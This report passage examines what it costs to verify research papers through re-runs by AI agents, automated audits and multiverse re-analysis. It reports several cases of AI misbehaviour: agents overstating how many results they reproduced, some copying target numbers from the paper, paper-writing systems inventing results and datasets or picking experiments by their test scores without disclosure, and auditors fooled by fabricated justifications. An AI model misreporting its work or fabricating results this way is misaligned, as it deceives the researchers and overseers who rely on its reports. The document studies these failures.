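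### What reading alone cannot establish

The FARS reviewers had the code and logs, which referees often do not get. *MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026) tested how experts judge AI-generated manuscripts without validating the experiments behind them. The researchers turned eight award-winning papers from ICML 2025, another leading machine-learning conference, into short specifications and gave these to six AI research systems. The 48 attempts produced 45 manuscripts, and the researchers excluded eight that were shorter than three pages. They submitted the other 37 to the automated reviewers of a conference for AI-written research, which accepted ten.

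Each of the ten papers then went to three human reviewers, who knew that an AI had written it. In 59% of their reviews, they reported fabricated or unsupported claims. Most of their ratings were between borderline reject and reject. The overall human and machine ratings of the ten papers had a correlation of only 0.29, which is indistinguishable from zero in such a small sample.

These manuscripts typically cost between $0.46 and $17.72 each to generate, depending on the system, so three reviews, at $2,160 in total, cost about 120 to 4,700 times as much. CycleResearcher, the $0.46 system, only writes text and cannot run experiments, so any new experimental result in its papers must be invented. Yet human reviewers rated its papers slightly better than those of the other systems and reported fabricated or unsupported claims in only a third of the reviews. This is the clearest sign in either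 study that an expert can read an invented result and accept it, although CycleResearcher wrote at most three of the ten papers, and some of the source papers were position papers that may not have called for experiments.

Some faults are easier to find by reading than others. The table lists the more relevant problems from the FARS audit, with how many of the 282 reviews described each one and how many of those also recorded a formal violation. The last column is a judgement about where a checker would have to look.

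| Problem | Described | Recorded as a violation | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed experimental design, such as an unfair comparison or a hidden bad run | 64 | 22 | The text for an unfair comparison, the logs for a hidden run |
| Numbers or claims that contradict each other | 37 | 19 | The text |
| Invented methods or baselines | 22 | 20 | The code |
| Fabricated results | 21 | 16 | The logs and raw output, or a new run |
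| Invented citations | 16 | 13 | A search for the cited work |
| Mathematical or logical errors | 7 | 3 | The text |

Reading is a good way to find a contradiction between the abstract and a table, a missing comparison or a claim that goes beyond the evidence. Reading cannot establish that the authors ran the experiment, that their code does what they describe or that they reported every run. Tang and colleagues' figures show only how often reviewers treated a problem as serious once they had noticed it, which does not establish the study's conclusion that reviewers reliably caught the most serious of these faults.

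Logs can't rule out every error either. If the X-ray program has learned to recognise one hospital's scanner, the claim about pneumonia is wrong even if the text, code and logs are consistent and none of them was falsified. Ma accepts a version of this objection and agrees that reproducing an empirical result needs separate treatment.

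## What it costs to run the experiments again

Rerunning a paper's experiments can settle questions that reading leaves open, if the experiments need only a computer. An AI agent can attempt to reproduce one small result for about $12, but most attempts fail, so each success costs about $66 on average. Repeating every experiment in a leading machine-learning paper would typically cost thousands of dollars in computer time.

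### The steps of a re-run

To re-run the invented chest X-ray paper, the checker first needs the code, the images and any released model weights (the numbers the model learned in training). Getting them takes almost no effort if everything is online and complete. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an AI agent inspect 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. Of these, 87 had released code, but only 8 had code that the agent could find for every result it traced.

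The checker then rebuilds the software environment, because research code often works only with particular versions of other programs. *PaperRepro* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes further obstacles common in the social sciences. A script may look for its data in a folder that exists only on the author's computer, need a file that another script must create first, or show a figure on screen without saving it. These faults don't make the result wrong, but each one takes time to fix.

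Next, the checker chooses which result to test. The X-ray paper's central claim is a gain from 85% to 90%, so testing it takes two training runs, one with the old method and one with the new. Running only the new method would halve the computer time but leave the gain untested. If the authors released the weights, the checker can skip training and measure the model's accuracy on the test images. This takes much less computer time, but it cannot show that the new training method produces such a model.

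Re-running an experiment takes computer time, and the checker then has to compare the new result with the reported one. The two rarely match exactly, because training usually involves random choices, so the checker needs a tolerance. Suppose the re-run gives 87% accuracy instead of 90%, and accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Two single runs would then typically differ by about 2.1 points, so a three-point gap is unremarkable. With ten re-runs, the checker could estimate their average accuracy to within about half a point, using ten times the computer time, but the reported 90% might still have come from one lucky run.

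The checker can stop if the new numbers match the original ones, but otherwise someone has to find the cause of the mismatch. That search takes expert time and has no fixed limit, so it can cost more than all the earlier steps combined.

### What an agent's attempt costs

Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, measured how well AI agents carry out these steps, using 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. For each paper, they looked for the experiment that needed the least computing but still supported the central claim. They chose one number in advance for the agent to reproduce, and set how close it had to get and a limit on GPU time. For one paper, on adapting a model that handles images and text, the agent had to reproduce an accuracy of 79.42% on a standard set of satellite images. The agent received the paper, links to whatever its authors had released and the target number, but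 had to work out the right settings itself.

Salunkhe and colleagues sorted the papers into three tiers by what their authors had released. The first two tiers test re-execution and the third tests reimplementation.

| Tier | What the authors released | What the agent has to do | Success rate of the best agent | Success rate of all four agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | Code, data and weights | Run the code or evaluate the model | 41% | 23% |
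| Retrain | Code and data | Train the model, then evaluate it | 27% | 22% |
| Reimplement | No code, but the data are public | Write the method from its description | 15% | 10% |

Only about a third of the classified conference papers belong in the easiest tier. Releasing code also helps people reproduce papers. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (Gundersen, 2025) reports that 86% of AI papers that shared code and data were fully or partially reproduced, compared with 33% of those that shared only data. Among papers that shared code, the quality of the code's documentation made no difference.

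The 41% looks low compared with results on CORE-Bench, an older test in which agents re-run released code. Recent models have nearly solved it, as Salunkhe and colleagues note, but it includes only papers whose code is known to work, which someone checking an arbitrary paper can't assume.

Four agents attempted 100 papers each, and 396 of the 400 runs started. Those runs cost $4,835 in model usage and GPU time, or $12.21 each. Of these, 73 succeeded, so the total cost per confirmed reproduction was about $66.

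| Agent | Total cost | Cost per run | Confirmed reproductions | Cost per confirmed reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | $1,353 | $13.66 | 27 | $50 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | $611 | $6.17 | 10 | $61 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | $1,035 | $10.45 | 13 | $80 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | $1,837 | $18.56 | 23 | $80 |

The agent with the cheapest runs was not the cheapest way to get a reproduction, because it failed nine times out of ten.

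GPU time made up 78% of the bill, or $3,776 at $2 per hour on an H100. At the $3.49 an hour used in *Athanor*, a confirmed reproduction would cost about $105, and at Amazon's list price of $6.88, about $192. Cheaper models would make less difference. Model usage for all of DeepSeek's runs cost only $15, and if every model had been free, the average cost per confirmed reproduction would still have been $52.

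A reproduction costs $66, compared with $2,160 for three expert reviews, but it confirms only one number. The $66 also excludes the work of choosing the targets, checking the links, estimating the computer time and grading the runs. It is an average over a batch, and the money spent covered 323 failures as well as 73 successes. A checker therefore can't buy a confirmation of one particular paper for $66, and trying a hard paper again may produce another failure.

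### Why a failed run does not show that the paper is wrong

A language model read the transcripts and assigned a main cause to 299 of the failures. In 76 of them, about a quarter, the agent ran the right experiment properly but got a number outside the tolerance. Nobody reproduced the same results by hand on the same computers, so even in these runs the gap could come from a mistake by the agent or ordinary variation between runs and machines, rather than an error in the paper.

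Most of the remaining failures had little to do with whether the papers were right. In 63 runs the agent wrote its own version of the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers, and in 46 it ran the wrong experiment. Software that would not install caused 24 failures, some because a package had no version for the cluster's type of processor. In other runs the agent measured the wrong released file. Some of those errors may be partly the authors' fault, since the released files for seven papers state a different setting from the paper.

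An agent's failure to reproduce a paper is only weak evidence that the paper is wrong. Suppose 90 of 100 papers are right, and an agent confirms 45% of those and none of the wrong ones. It then confirms about 40 papers, which is close to the best rate in *RECLAIM*. About 50 right papers and all 10 wrong ones fail, so failing raises the chance that a paper is wrong from 10% to 17%. If the agent confirmed only 15 papers, which matches the best agent's rate when it had no code, the chance would rise to just under 12%. A success is much stronger evidence that a paper is right, provided the agent really ran the experiment.

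People do considerably better than these agents at rebuilding methods. Edward Raff, cited by Salunkhe and colleagues, reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without using the original code. The comparison with the agents' 15% is loose because the papers and the standard of success were different, but it suggests that a person could have reproduced many of the results that the agents failed to reproduce.

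Most failed runs would probably still have failed with more computer time. On average they used 29% of their budget. The papers with the largest budget, 96 GPU-hours, had the worst results. Only one of their 48 runs succeeded, and the 48 runs used 6.2% of the time allowed. Agents stopped after mistakes that extra GPU time alone would not fix. Salunkhe and colleagues suspect that papers with expensive experiments are also harder to reproduce, because they more often require a full training run. The average run cost $12, but it would have cost about $54 if every agent had used its whole budget.

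Each agent attempted each paper only once, and a second attempt might have produced a different result. In *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*, a coding agent completed all twelve of its runs on four papers, but repeated runs differed in how closely the numbers matched.

The tests also excluded Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost, so the success rates don't show what the strongest agents can do. But a stronger general model is not necessarily better at this task. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Hughes, 2026) describes Faraday, a 27-billion-parameter agent trained to direct coding agents in replicating papers. Faraday outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on tasks it had not seen in training. An automated judge scored the attempts against automatically generated criteria, though Hughes reports that its scores agreed with human assessments.

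### The cost of grading a reproduction

A checker cannot rely on an agent's own report of whether it reproduced a result. The agents in *RECLAIM* claimed 128 reproductions, but an audit confirmed only 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43, of which at most 10 could be right, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed only 19 when the audit confirmed 27.

The auditor was another model, Claude Sonnet 5, which traced each reported number back to the command that produced it. It could recalculate results from saved output but did not repeat the experiment. It gave a zero to any run that copied the answer from the paper or wrote it directly into the code. Three people also split the runs and graded them without seeing the auditor's scores.

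The auditor's "reproduced" verdicts agreed with people's at an F1 of 0.82. F1 combines the share of the auditor's "reproduced" verdicts that people agreed with and the share of people's "reproduced" verdicts that the auditor also gave. If false positives and false negatives were equally common, people would have accepted about 60 of the 73 reproductions. Counting only those 60 would raise the cost per reproduction from $66 to about $81.

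*PaperBench* (2025), in which agents rebuild 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, uses a more detailed method. Its developers worked with the original authors to break each paper into a hierarchy of criteria, so a grader can give partial credit. Salunkhe and colleagues report that its automated judge reached an F1 of 0.83 against human graders on individual criteria. This is not directly comparable with the earlier score, which concerns verdicts on whole runs.

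Grading by experts could easily cost more than the runs. Suppose a doctoral student whose time costs $40 an hour needs half an hour to inspect the logs of one run. Grading all 396 runs would then cost $7,920, compared with $4,835 for producing them. Salunkhe and colleagues list the auditor model's prices as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Suppose an audit reads 500,000 tokens and writes 10,000. It would then cost $1.10, or $436 for all the runs. A model can therefore make grading a minor expense, though some of its verdicts will be disputed.

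### A public attempt on 2,226 papers

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and the research site alphaXiv invited the public to use coding agents to try to reproduce papers from that year's ICML. Participants published logbooks of what their agents had tried, and an automated judge assessed the logbooks claim by claim. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 people produced 6,816 logbooks in 19 days, covering 2,226 papers and 35,908 claims.

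In 266 papers, or 12%, the judge found that every claim had been reproduced. It found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers, which is a weak test because the average paper has 16 claims. In 23% of the papers, at least one claim was false or in dispute. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, or 11% of the total. The rate must be higher among papers that more than one team tried to reproduce, because a conflict requires at least two attempts.

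The real faults included a flawed theorem, a mismatch between the formula in a paper and the one in its code, and test results distorted by padding, the filler that makes texts equal in length. Authors have confirmed several findings and begun corrections. But further review showed that some of the refutations were wrong. The organisers re-checked every claimed refutation, work that a venue would have to plan for if it relied on agents to challenge papers.

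A claim could count as verified without a faithful re-run. Under Hugging Face's (2026) rules, a logbook earned two points for fully reproducing or refuting a claim and one for a "toy-scale" reproduction. Participants could replace the language model in an experiment with a similar open one and still earn full marks, unless the model was the paper's contribution. This made some papers affordable to check, but a different model can give a different result.

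Some toy-scale tests had little bearing on the original claim. In *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, JIghomena attempted to reproduce a paper about handling long texts in segments. The agent gave Claude Haiku 4.5 ten mathematics problems, twice each, and accuracy was 30% with either one attempt or two. The logbook labels this a proxy and lists an expected score of two points for toy-scale results. But the experiment did not use the paper's method, so it could not show whether the method works.

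The organisers' spending is only a lower limit on the cost. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) promised $20 of GPU credit to each of the first 750 participants, or $15,000 in total, and prizes added $4,500 in credits. Together these come to about $73 per fully reproduced paper, excluding the participants' time and most of their model usage. If each participant spent five hours supervising an agent, at $40 an hour, their labour would cost about $244,000, or $920 per fully reproduced paper.

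### Re-running social science

Re-running a paper's code costs less in the social sciences, where many results come from statistical analyses that run on an ordinary computer. Zhang and colleagues built PaperRepro to assess such papers using the authors' code and data. One agent sets up the software and plans the order of the scripts, a second runs them and saves the results, and a third compares these with the paper's tables and figures. The third agent then scores the paper from 1 (major findings can't be reproduced) to 4 (fully reproducible).

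The system gave the right score to 44.6% of 112 papers that people had already assessed, and cost $1.93 per paper in model usage. CORE-Agent, an earlier system designed for CORE-Bench, was right only 21.4% of the time and cost $2.00 per paper. Both used GPT-4o, an old model, so current models might do much better.

The published percentages and failure counts imply that 20 of the 112 papers had major findings that people could not reproduce. PaperRepro flagged 17 of these, or 85%, but it also flagged 32 of the other 92 papers, so only about a third of its 49 flags were correct. Most of the false alarms came from software problems, scripts in the wrong order or missing output files, and two may reflect mistakes in the human scores.

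A tool with this pattern of errors could help people decide which papers to check themselves. When Zhang and colleagues compared the system with a human expert on one *Nature* paper, the expert took about an hour and PaperRepro took 15 minutes. If an hour is typical and costs $120, experts would charge $13,440 to check all 112 papers. Running PaperRepro on every paper and sending only the 49 flagged ones to experts would cost about $6,100, less than half as much, but three of the 20 irreproducible papers would not be flagged. An hour may be too little for difficult papers. A manual project on 110 social science papers involved 347 researchers.

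### How much human time agents save

In *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed*, Thareja, Ruth and colleagues (2026) recorded how much time people still spent when an agent did most of the technical work. They used Claude Opus 4.6 on FABRIC, a network of computers for research experiments, and reviewed the agent's plans, code and results as it worked.

| Case | Hours with AI | Estimated hours without AI | Model usage |
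|---|---|---|---|
| Four papers on controlling internet congestion | 12 | 70 | $8 |
| A molecular simulation benchmark | 6 | 25 | $10 |
| A genomics study of proteins under stress | 10 | 60 | $16 |

At $120 an hour, the 28 hours of human work cost $3,360, about a hundred times the $34 spent on the model. Without AI, the work would have taken an estimated 155 hours and cost $18,600. The saving was four- to sixfold, depending on the case, but the baseline is weak because the researchers estimated the manual hours from memory of similar work, after doing the AI-assisted version themselves. They regard the figure as a rough indication, not a measured speed-up.

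Another reason to doubt that an outsider would save as much is that Berent Aldikacti, the first author of the genomics study, was on the team that reproduced it. The agent could not work out the order of the scripts in parts of that study until a biologist explained which data went into which step. It also chose unsuitable statistical tests. An outside checker might have spent days finding these problems or accepted the faulty output.

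The genomics case also shows how hard it can be to tell what caused a mismatch. Thareja and colleagues confirmed six of the study's eight conclusions and found partial support for another. The remaining conclusion failed because a different bacterial strain ranked first in one comparison. They attribute this to missing data on one strain in the public archive, so the conclusion may still be right.

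### The computing that a re-run cannot avoid

An agent can reduce the labour in a re-run, but a faithful re-run still needs the computing of the experiment it repeats. If that experiment takes H GPU-hours at a price of p dollars per hour, then

cost of a re-run = H × p + a

where a is everything else, including set-up, model usage, grading and the investigation of any mismatch. Better agents mainly reduce a, so H × p is a floor.

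When experiments are small, almost the whole cost of re-running them is labour and model usage. Those in the AI-written paper on sea-surface temperature took only 78.7 seconds on a laptop chip. But in *Athanor*, GPU time accounted for $10,800 of the total cost of about $11,870. A checker could skip the failed experiments and repeat only those behind the final results. If these used a third of the GPU time (an invented share), re-running them would cost $3,600 plus set-up, for a cost ratio of at least 0.3. Re-running experiments can therefore cost less than generating the result, even when it is expensive in absolute terms.

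SAI, a project co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, estimated the minimum cost of repeating in full the experiments in some of the most prominent machine learning papers. It reviewed all 168 papers that ICML 2026 selected for oral presentation and tried to re-run those with usable code. Huxiu's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026) reports that the median cost was about $8,900 per paper at Google's public cloud prices. Of the 105 papers in the estimate, 17 would cost more than $100,000 to repeat, and the most expensive would cost nearly $2.2 million.

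SAI reproduced more than 80% of the claims in only 8 of the 105 papers. For the median paper, it reproduced 28% to 30% of the claims, or 42% to 50% after excluding experiments that it had not run, had stopped early or could not fit on its hardware. So part of the shortfall comes from the cost of computing rather than faults in the papers.

The $8,900 median is more than 700 times the average cost of a run in *RECLAIM*, mainly because SAI priced all of a paper's experiments. *RECLAIM* used only the cheapest experiment that supported the central claim and excluded any that needed more than 96 GPU-hours, which at $2 an hour limits the GPU cost to $192 per attempt. Its runs also cost less because agents often stopped before finishing.

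Verifying a claim can take less computing than the original experiment did if a smaller experiment tests the same claim. The original molecular simulation study used graphics processors and up to 32 million atoms. Thareja and colleagues used ordinary processors and at most 256,000 atoms, and still confirmed the study's main conclusion, that moving data between parts of the computer limits the speed of large simulations. But they could not test the study's comparison of two software packages for graphics processors, because their experiment didn't use any.

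Shrinking an experiment can also remove the effect it is supposed to detect. In the genomics case, the agent first ran some analyses on reduced datasets and got statistically meaningless results. At the ICML event, short experiments missed counterexamples that appeared only in longer runs. Someone who knows the field has to decide whether a smaller test is adequate, and the time this takes offsets some of the computer time saved.

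SAI found four papers whose experiments nobody can repeat as originally run, whatever the budget, because they depend on AI models that are no longer available online.

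## Automated audits of papers, code and logs

An automated audit looks for faults in a finished paper, usually without repeating its experiments. An AI model can read a paper and list its apparent errors for less than a dollar, and the better systems catch 60% to 80% of the errors that researchers insert into papers as a test. An auditor with the code, data and logs can also find faults that can't be detected from the text, but re-analysing the data raises the price to tens of dollars. In both cases, paying experts to separate real faults from false alarms can easily cost more than the audit.

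### AI reviews for a whole conference

In autumn 2025, the AI conference AAAI-26 gave each of the 22,977 papers in full review one AI review, labelled as such, alongside at least two human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which examined each paper's framing, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance in separate stages. It could run Python code to test a calculation and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it, but gave no score or recommendation.

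The system finished all the reviews in under 24 hours for less than $1 per paper, or under $23,000 in total. Two human reviews of every paper, at six hours per review and $120 an hour, would be worth about $33 million. The AI price doesn't include the work of building the system and inspecting its output.

In a voluntary survey with 5,834 responses, participants rated the AI reviews better than the human ones at finding technical errors, but more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors. Among reviewers and committee members, 47% agreed that the AI had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 14% reported that the AI review changed their view of the paper.

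These opinions can't provide a detection rate, so the team also planted 783 flaws in papers from the previous year's conference. The system found 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single prompt. It did best on correctness (76%) and worst on significance (45%). The test did not measure false alarms.

### Real errors and planted errors

Benchmarks of real errors are small because somebody has to confirm that each error is genuine. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes SPOT, a benchmark of 83 papers with 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors. Only 6.1% of its flags matched a known error, so a reader would have to check about 16 flags for each match. Some of the other flags may have been real errors that nobody had recorded, although the researchers thought this unlikely.

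Newer systems do much better. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on 29 SPOT errors in equations and proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them in a single pass. Google's tool, which divides a paper into segments and uses more computing on the difficult ones, found 89.7%. The paper lists these results beside SPOT's original 21.1%, but this comparison exaggerates the progress because the older figure covers every type of error, including duplicated images, and comes from a stricter grader. On equations and proofs alone, o3 had already found 62.6% when given four attempts.

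Researchers can run larger tests by planting errors in papers. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers and tested twelve AI reviewers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The table gives the highest detection rate in each test and the false alarms of the system that achieved it.

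| Test | Errors | Best detection rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | 91 real errors in ten fields | 21% | 94% of flags |
| Jayaram and colleagues | 29 real errors in equations and proofs | 90% | Not measured on these papers |
| Biswas and colleagues | 783 planted in AI papers | 64% | Not measured |
| Litvak | 100 planted in psychology papers | 71% | Not measured |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | 177 planted | 71% | 3% of flags |
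| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | 180 planted | 81% | 13% of flags |

Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, obtained a similar best result of 71.6% with errors planted in papers from eight subject areas. Nobody knows how closely planted errors resemble those that authors make. If real errors are subtler, detection rates for real errors are lower.

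Detection rates also depend heavily on the model and its instructions. When Zubeldia's team gave three leading models the same one-sentence request for a referee report, the models found 12%, 37% and 60% of the errors in the astrophysics papers. The coding agent Claude Code found 29% with that request and 61% with detailed instructions. It had the tools to check calculations in both cases, but with the short request it read the paper and replied without writing any code.

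Missing information is especially hard to notice. Together, the systems caught 93 of Litvak's 100 planted errors, and the seven they all missed were deletions. In one paper, for example, he removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. A careful referee might ask about this, but no AI reviewer did.

Litvak's best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 planted errors at a cost of $0.30 per paper, or about 4 cents per error. Refine.ink, a commercial review service, found 57 at about $50 per paper, or $8.77 per error. Someone still has to read the comments, 512 from GPT-5.5 and 305 from Refine.ink. If an expert at $120 an hour needs three minutes for each comment, the cost per planted error found rises to about $43 with GPT-5.5 and $41 with Refine.ink. Some of the remaining comments may have identified real faults in the original papers, but Litvak did not check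 for this.

An auditor who notices an inconsistency in a theoretical paper may still have to construct a counterexample to refute it. In *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?*, Toda (2026) asked several AI models to check four published papers with errors that he had helped to identify or correct. ChatGPT Pro did best and occasionally produced counterexamples and corrected proofs. He concluded that a competent economist working with a leading model could outperform current refereeing, but that AI could not yet refute economic theory on its own. Four papers are too few to estimate a detection rate. Toda also already knew what was wrong with them, whereas an editor with an unfamiliar paper would have to work out which of the AI's objections were sound.

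### False alarms and expert hours

A false-alarm rate can mean the share of flags that are false or the share of sound papers that receive a false flag. Zubeldia's team reports the share of flags. Their system, Skepthical, reads a paper's cited sources and runs code to check the numbers. It raised 106 flags on the 15 astrophysics papers without planted errors, and three were clearly false. If those three were on different papers, 20% of the papers received a false flag. Flags about mathematics were the least reliable. Across the leading systems, 30% of them were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

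Google's tool was offered to authors before they submitted papers to ICML, a machine learning conference. Of the 733 users who answered a survey, 35% said it had found a theoretical gap that took more than an hour to fix, but only 65% considered its feedback mostly or entirely factual. At STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science, the figures were 12% and 56%.

Some tools raise far more false alarms. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) describes a program that checks manuscripts for faulty references and other problems. The program produced 65 findings per paper. An AI judge examined 379 of them and rated 14% true, 60% false and 26% uncertain. Most of the false findings arose when the program searched by title for references that had no standard identifier. Its simpler checks found 67 of 68 planted citation and cross-reference errors without a false alarm. Even a true finding may not matter much.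 In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker found errors in published AI papers, but most were minor and left the main conclusions intact.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a conference audits 1,000 papers, of which 6% are seriously flawed. The audit detects 60% of the flawed papers and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. It therefore flags 36 of the 60 flawed papers and 94 of the 940 sound ones. If an expert needs two hours to settle each flag, the 130 flags take 260 hours, or about seven hours per error found, and 24 flawed papers go undetected. In general,

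expert hours per error found = h × [1 + (1 − p) × f / (p × d)]

where h is the time needed to settle a flag, p is the share of papers that are flawed, d is the detection rate and f is the share of sound papers flagged. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | True flags | False flags | Expert hours per error found | Flawed papers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 36 | 94 | 7 | 24 |
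| The audit detects 90% of flawed papers | 54 | 94 | 5.5 | 6 |
| The audit flags only 2% of sound papers | 36 | 19 | 3 | 24 |
| Only 1% of papers are flawed | 6 | 99 | 35 | 4 |

At $120 an hour, the 260 hours cost $31,200. The audit adds $1,000 at $1 per paper, about 3% of the total. Using the audit to decide where experts should look is much cheaper than having an expert spend six hours on each of the 1,000 papers, which would cost $720,000, or $12,000 per flawed paper even if the experts caught all 60. With the audit, the conference pays about $890 per flawed paper found, but about 3% of the papers without a flag are seriously flawed.

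Finding invented citations, which are rare in most papers, resembles the case in the last row of the table. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that detect them, assumes that 2% of citations at a conference are invented. At that rate, a tool can catch 90% of invented citations and still be unusable, because if it also flags about 35% of genuine ones, more than 19 out of 20 of its flags are false.

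### Lenient reviewers and fabricated answers

Planted-error tests don't show how well an auditor performs when an author is trying to deceive it. Ananya (2026) reported on AI auditors' vulnerability to such deception in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*, published in Science News in July. In an experiment at the NeurIPS 2024 conference, for example, an AI assistant checked whether authors had completed a list of good research practices, and authors could pass the check with fabricated justifications.

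AI reviewers can also be too generous without any deception. In *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, Verma (2026) describes asking six OpenAI models to review 137 manuscripts from a 2017 computational linguistics conference. Four of the models accepted nearly all the papers, and the other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two thirds. The conference accepted less than a quarter. Recommendations this lenient are a poor way to choose between papers, but they don't prove that the models missed errors, since conferences also reject sound papers for lack of novelty.

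*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) cites the NeurIPS experiment to argue against AI systems that imitate reviews or predict reviewers' scores. The paper argues that AI should test claims and leave evidence that a person can inspect. An author who invents an explanation for an AI reviewer would find it harder to invent code that produces the reported result, but an auditor needs more than the paper's text to run this kind of check.

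### What code and logs reveal

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much the extra material helps. They studied two systems that write papers, Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist, and looked for four faults: choosing easy test datasets, letting test data leak into training, misusing performance measures, and choosing which experiment to report by its test result. The systems worked on invented puzzles with coloured shapes, so they could not have learned the answers during training.

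In one run, Agent Laboratory reported 71% accuracy on data with deliberate labelling errors that should have limited accuracy to about 70%. Its code showed that it had tested the method on only part of the data. In another run, it made up a dataset, and the reason recorded in the logs was faster training or prototyping. Neither paper disclosed what had happened, so readers could not have known from the text alone.

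Selective reporting is even harder to detect from outside. The researchers gave The AI Scientist sets of five candidate experiments, altered so that those with the worst results in training and validation had the best results on the test data. The system chose the worst candidate in 49% of 200 trials, but never chose it when the test results were unaltered. A paper that reported only the chosen experiment would look normal, and its code might too, because the number of experiments the system discarded appears in the logs and not in the code for the chosen one.

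Luo and colleagues then asked an AI auditor to decide whether papers contained such faults. With only the paper, it was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. Adding the logs and code raised its accuracy to 74%. The logs helped it detect problems with dataset choice, performance measures and selective reporting, and the code further helped it detect faulty implementations.

The F1 scores, which account for both missed faults and false alarms, rose from 0.48 to 0.75. If half the test papers were flawed, these figures imply that the auditor detected 45% of the flawed papers from the text alone and wrongly flagged 43% of the sound ones. With logs and code, it detected 78% and wrongly flagged 30%. In the invented conference, an auditor with the second pair of rates would produce 47 true flags and 282 false ones, and checking them would take 14 expert hours per error found. Current models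 may well do better than those of 2025, but a conference would need to measure their false alarms before relying on them.

Auditing a *RECLAIM* run costs an estimated $1.10 or so, which suggests that audits need not be expensive. Getting the material to audit is often harder, because few of the conference papers that Iversen and colleagues examined had code for every result the agent traced.

### Re-analysing a paper in many ways

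An auditor that has the data can also test how far a conclusion depends on the authors' choices. In a study of a new policy, for example, researchers must decide which companies to include, how to measure the outcome and which statistical test to use, and several options may be defensible. A multiverse analysis runs many combinations of the defensible options and records how often the conclusion holds.

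In one finance project, 343 researchers tested the same six hypotheses on the same data, which took about 27 years of work in total. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, ran a similar exercise with 150 AI agents for $1,558 in about 25 hours. The agents disagreed for much the same reasons as people do, though they tried a narrower range of methods. Reviews from other agents hardly reduced the disagreement. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports reduced it sharply among agents that measured the same thing, but mainly because they copied the reports.

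Gao and Xiao designed agentic multiverse analysis, a system that gives separate tasks to different agents. One agent reproduces a paper's main estimate from the authors' data. Another lists the possible analysis choices, which numbered 138 to 266 per paper. A third rates each choice as valid, questionable or invalid and selects the significance test before any results exist. A program then runs a grid of combinations, typically 100 to 250, and a separate agent has to approve the program's code before anyone uses the results. Other agents compare the results with the published text and write a report.

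Gao and Xiao applied the system to ten papers from a leading management journal. It cost $28 to $96 per paper, with a median of $56, and took a median of 3.2 hours of agent time. The agents reproduced the main estimates of all ten papers. This success rate is much higher than those for re-running machine-learning papers, but Gao and Xiao had chosen only papers whose published data and code or documentation made reproduction possible.

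The results of the variations were much less uniform. The table shows six of the ten papers, which the researchers identify only by letter. A conclusion survives a variation if the effect is statistically significant and in the published direction.

| Paper | Variations with the published direction | Variations in which the conclusion survives | What the variations revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 30% | The effect is about half the published size |
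| F (main result) | 100% | 67% | The conclusion survives whenever the analysis uses the authors' preferred form of the model |
| J | 93% | 47% | Nearly all the surviving variations also show an effect before the treatment began |
| C | 95% | 3% | Significance disappears when the test reflects how the treatment was assigned |
| H | 77% | 0% | The published method produces about four fifths of the estimate when there is no effect |
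| E | 22% | 0% | The estimate comes from comparisons with groups that had already received the treatment |

Paper C shows how a routine statistical choice can decide a result. Suppose ten states adopt a policy and a researcher studies 5,000 shops in them. Shops in the same state share its economy and weather, so they do not provide 5,000 independent tests of the policy. If a significance test treats them as independent, an ordinary difference between states can look like an effect of the policy. Paper C made a similar choice. When the agents used a test at the level where the treatment was assigned, the p-value (the chance of a result at least this strong if there is no effect) rose from below 0.001 to 0.15.

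Paper J shows why the survival rate can mislead. Its conclusion survived in 91 variations (47%), but 90 of those also found an "effect" on outcomes from before the treatment, which the treatment cannot have caused. A reader who looked only at the survival rate would think the paper was one of the more reliable.

Five of the ten papers contained an explicit statement about the soundness of their analysis that their own data did not support. One paper reported that changing the level of the significance test made no difference, but all its main results lost significance when the agents made that change. Such contradictions are probably the most useful output for an editor, who can confirm one without deciding which method is best.

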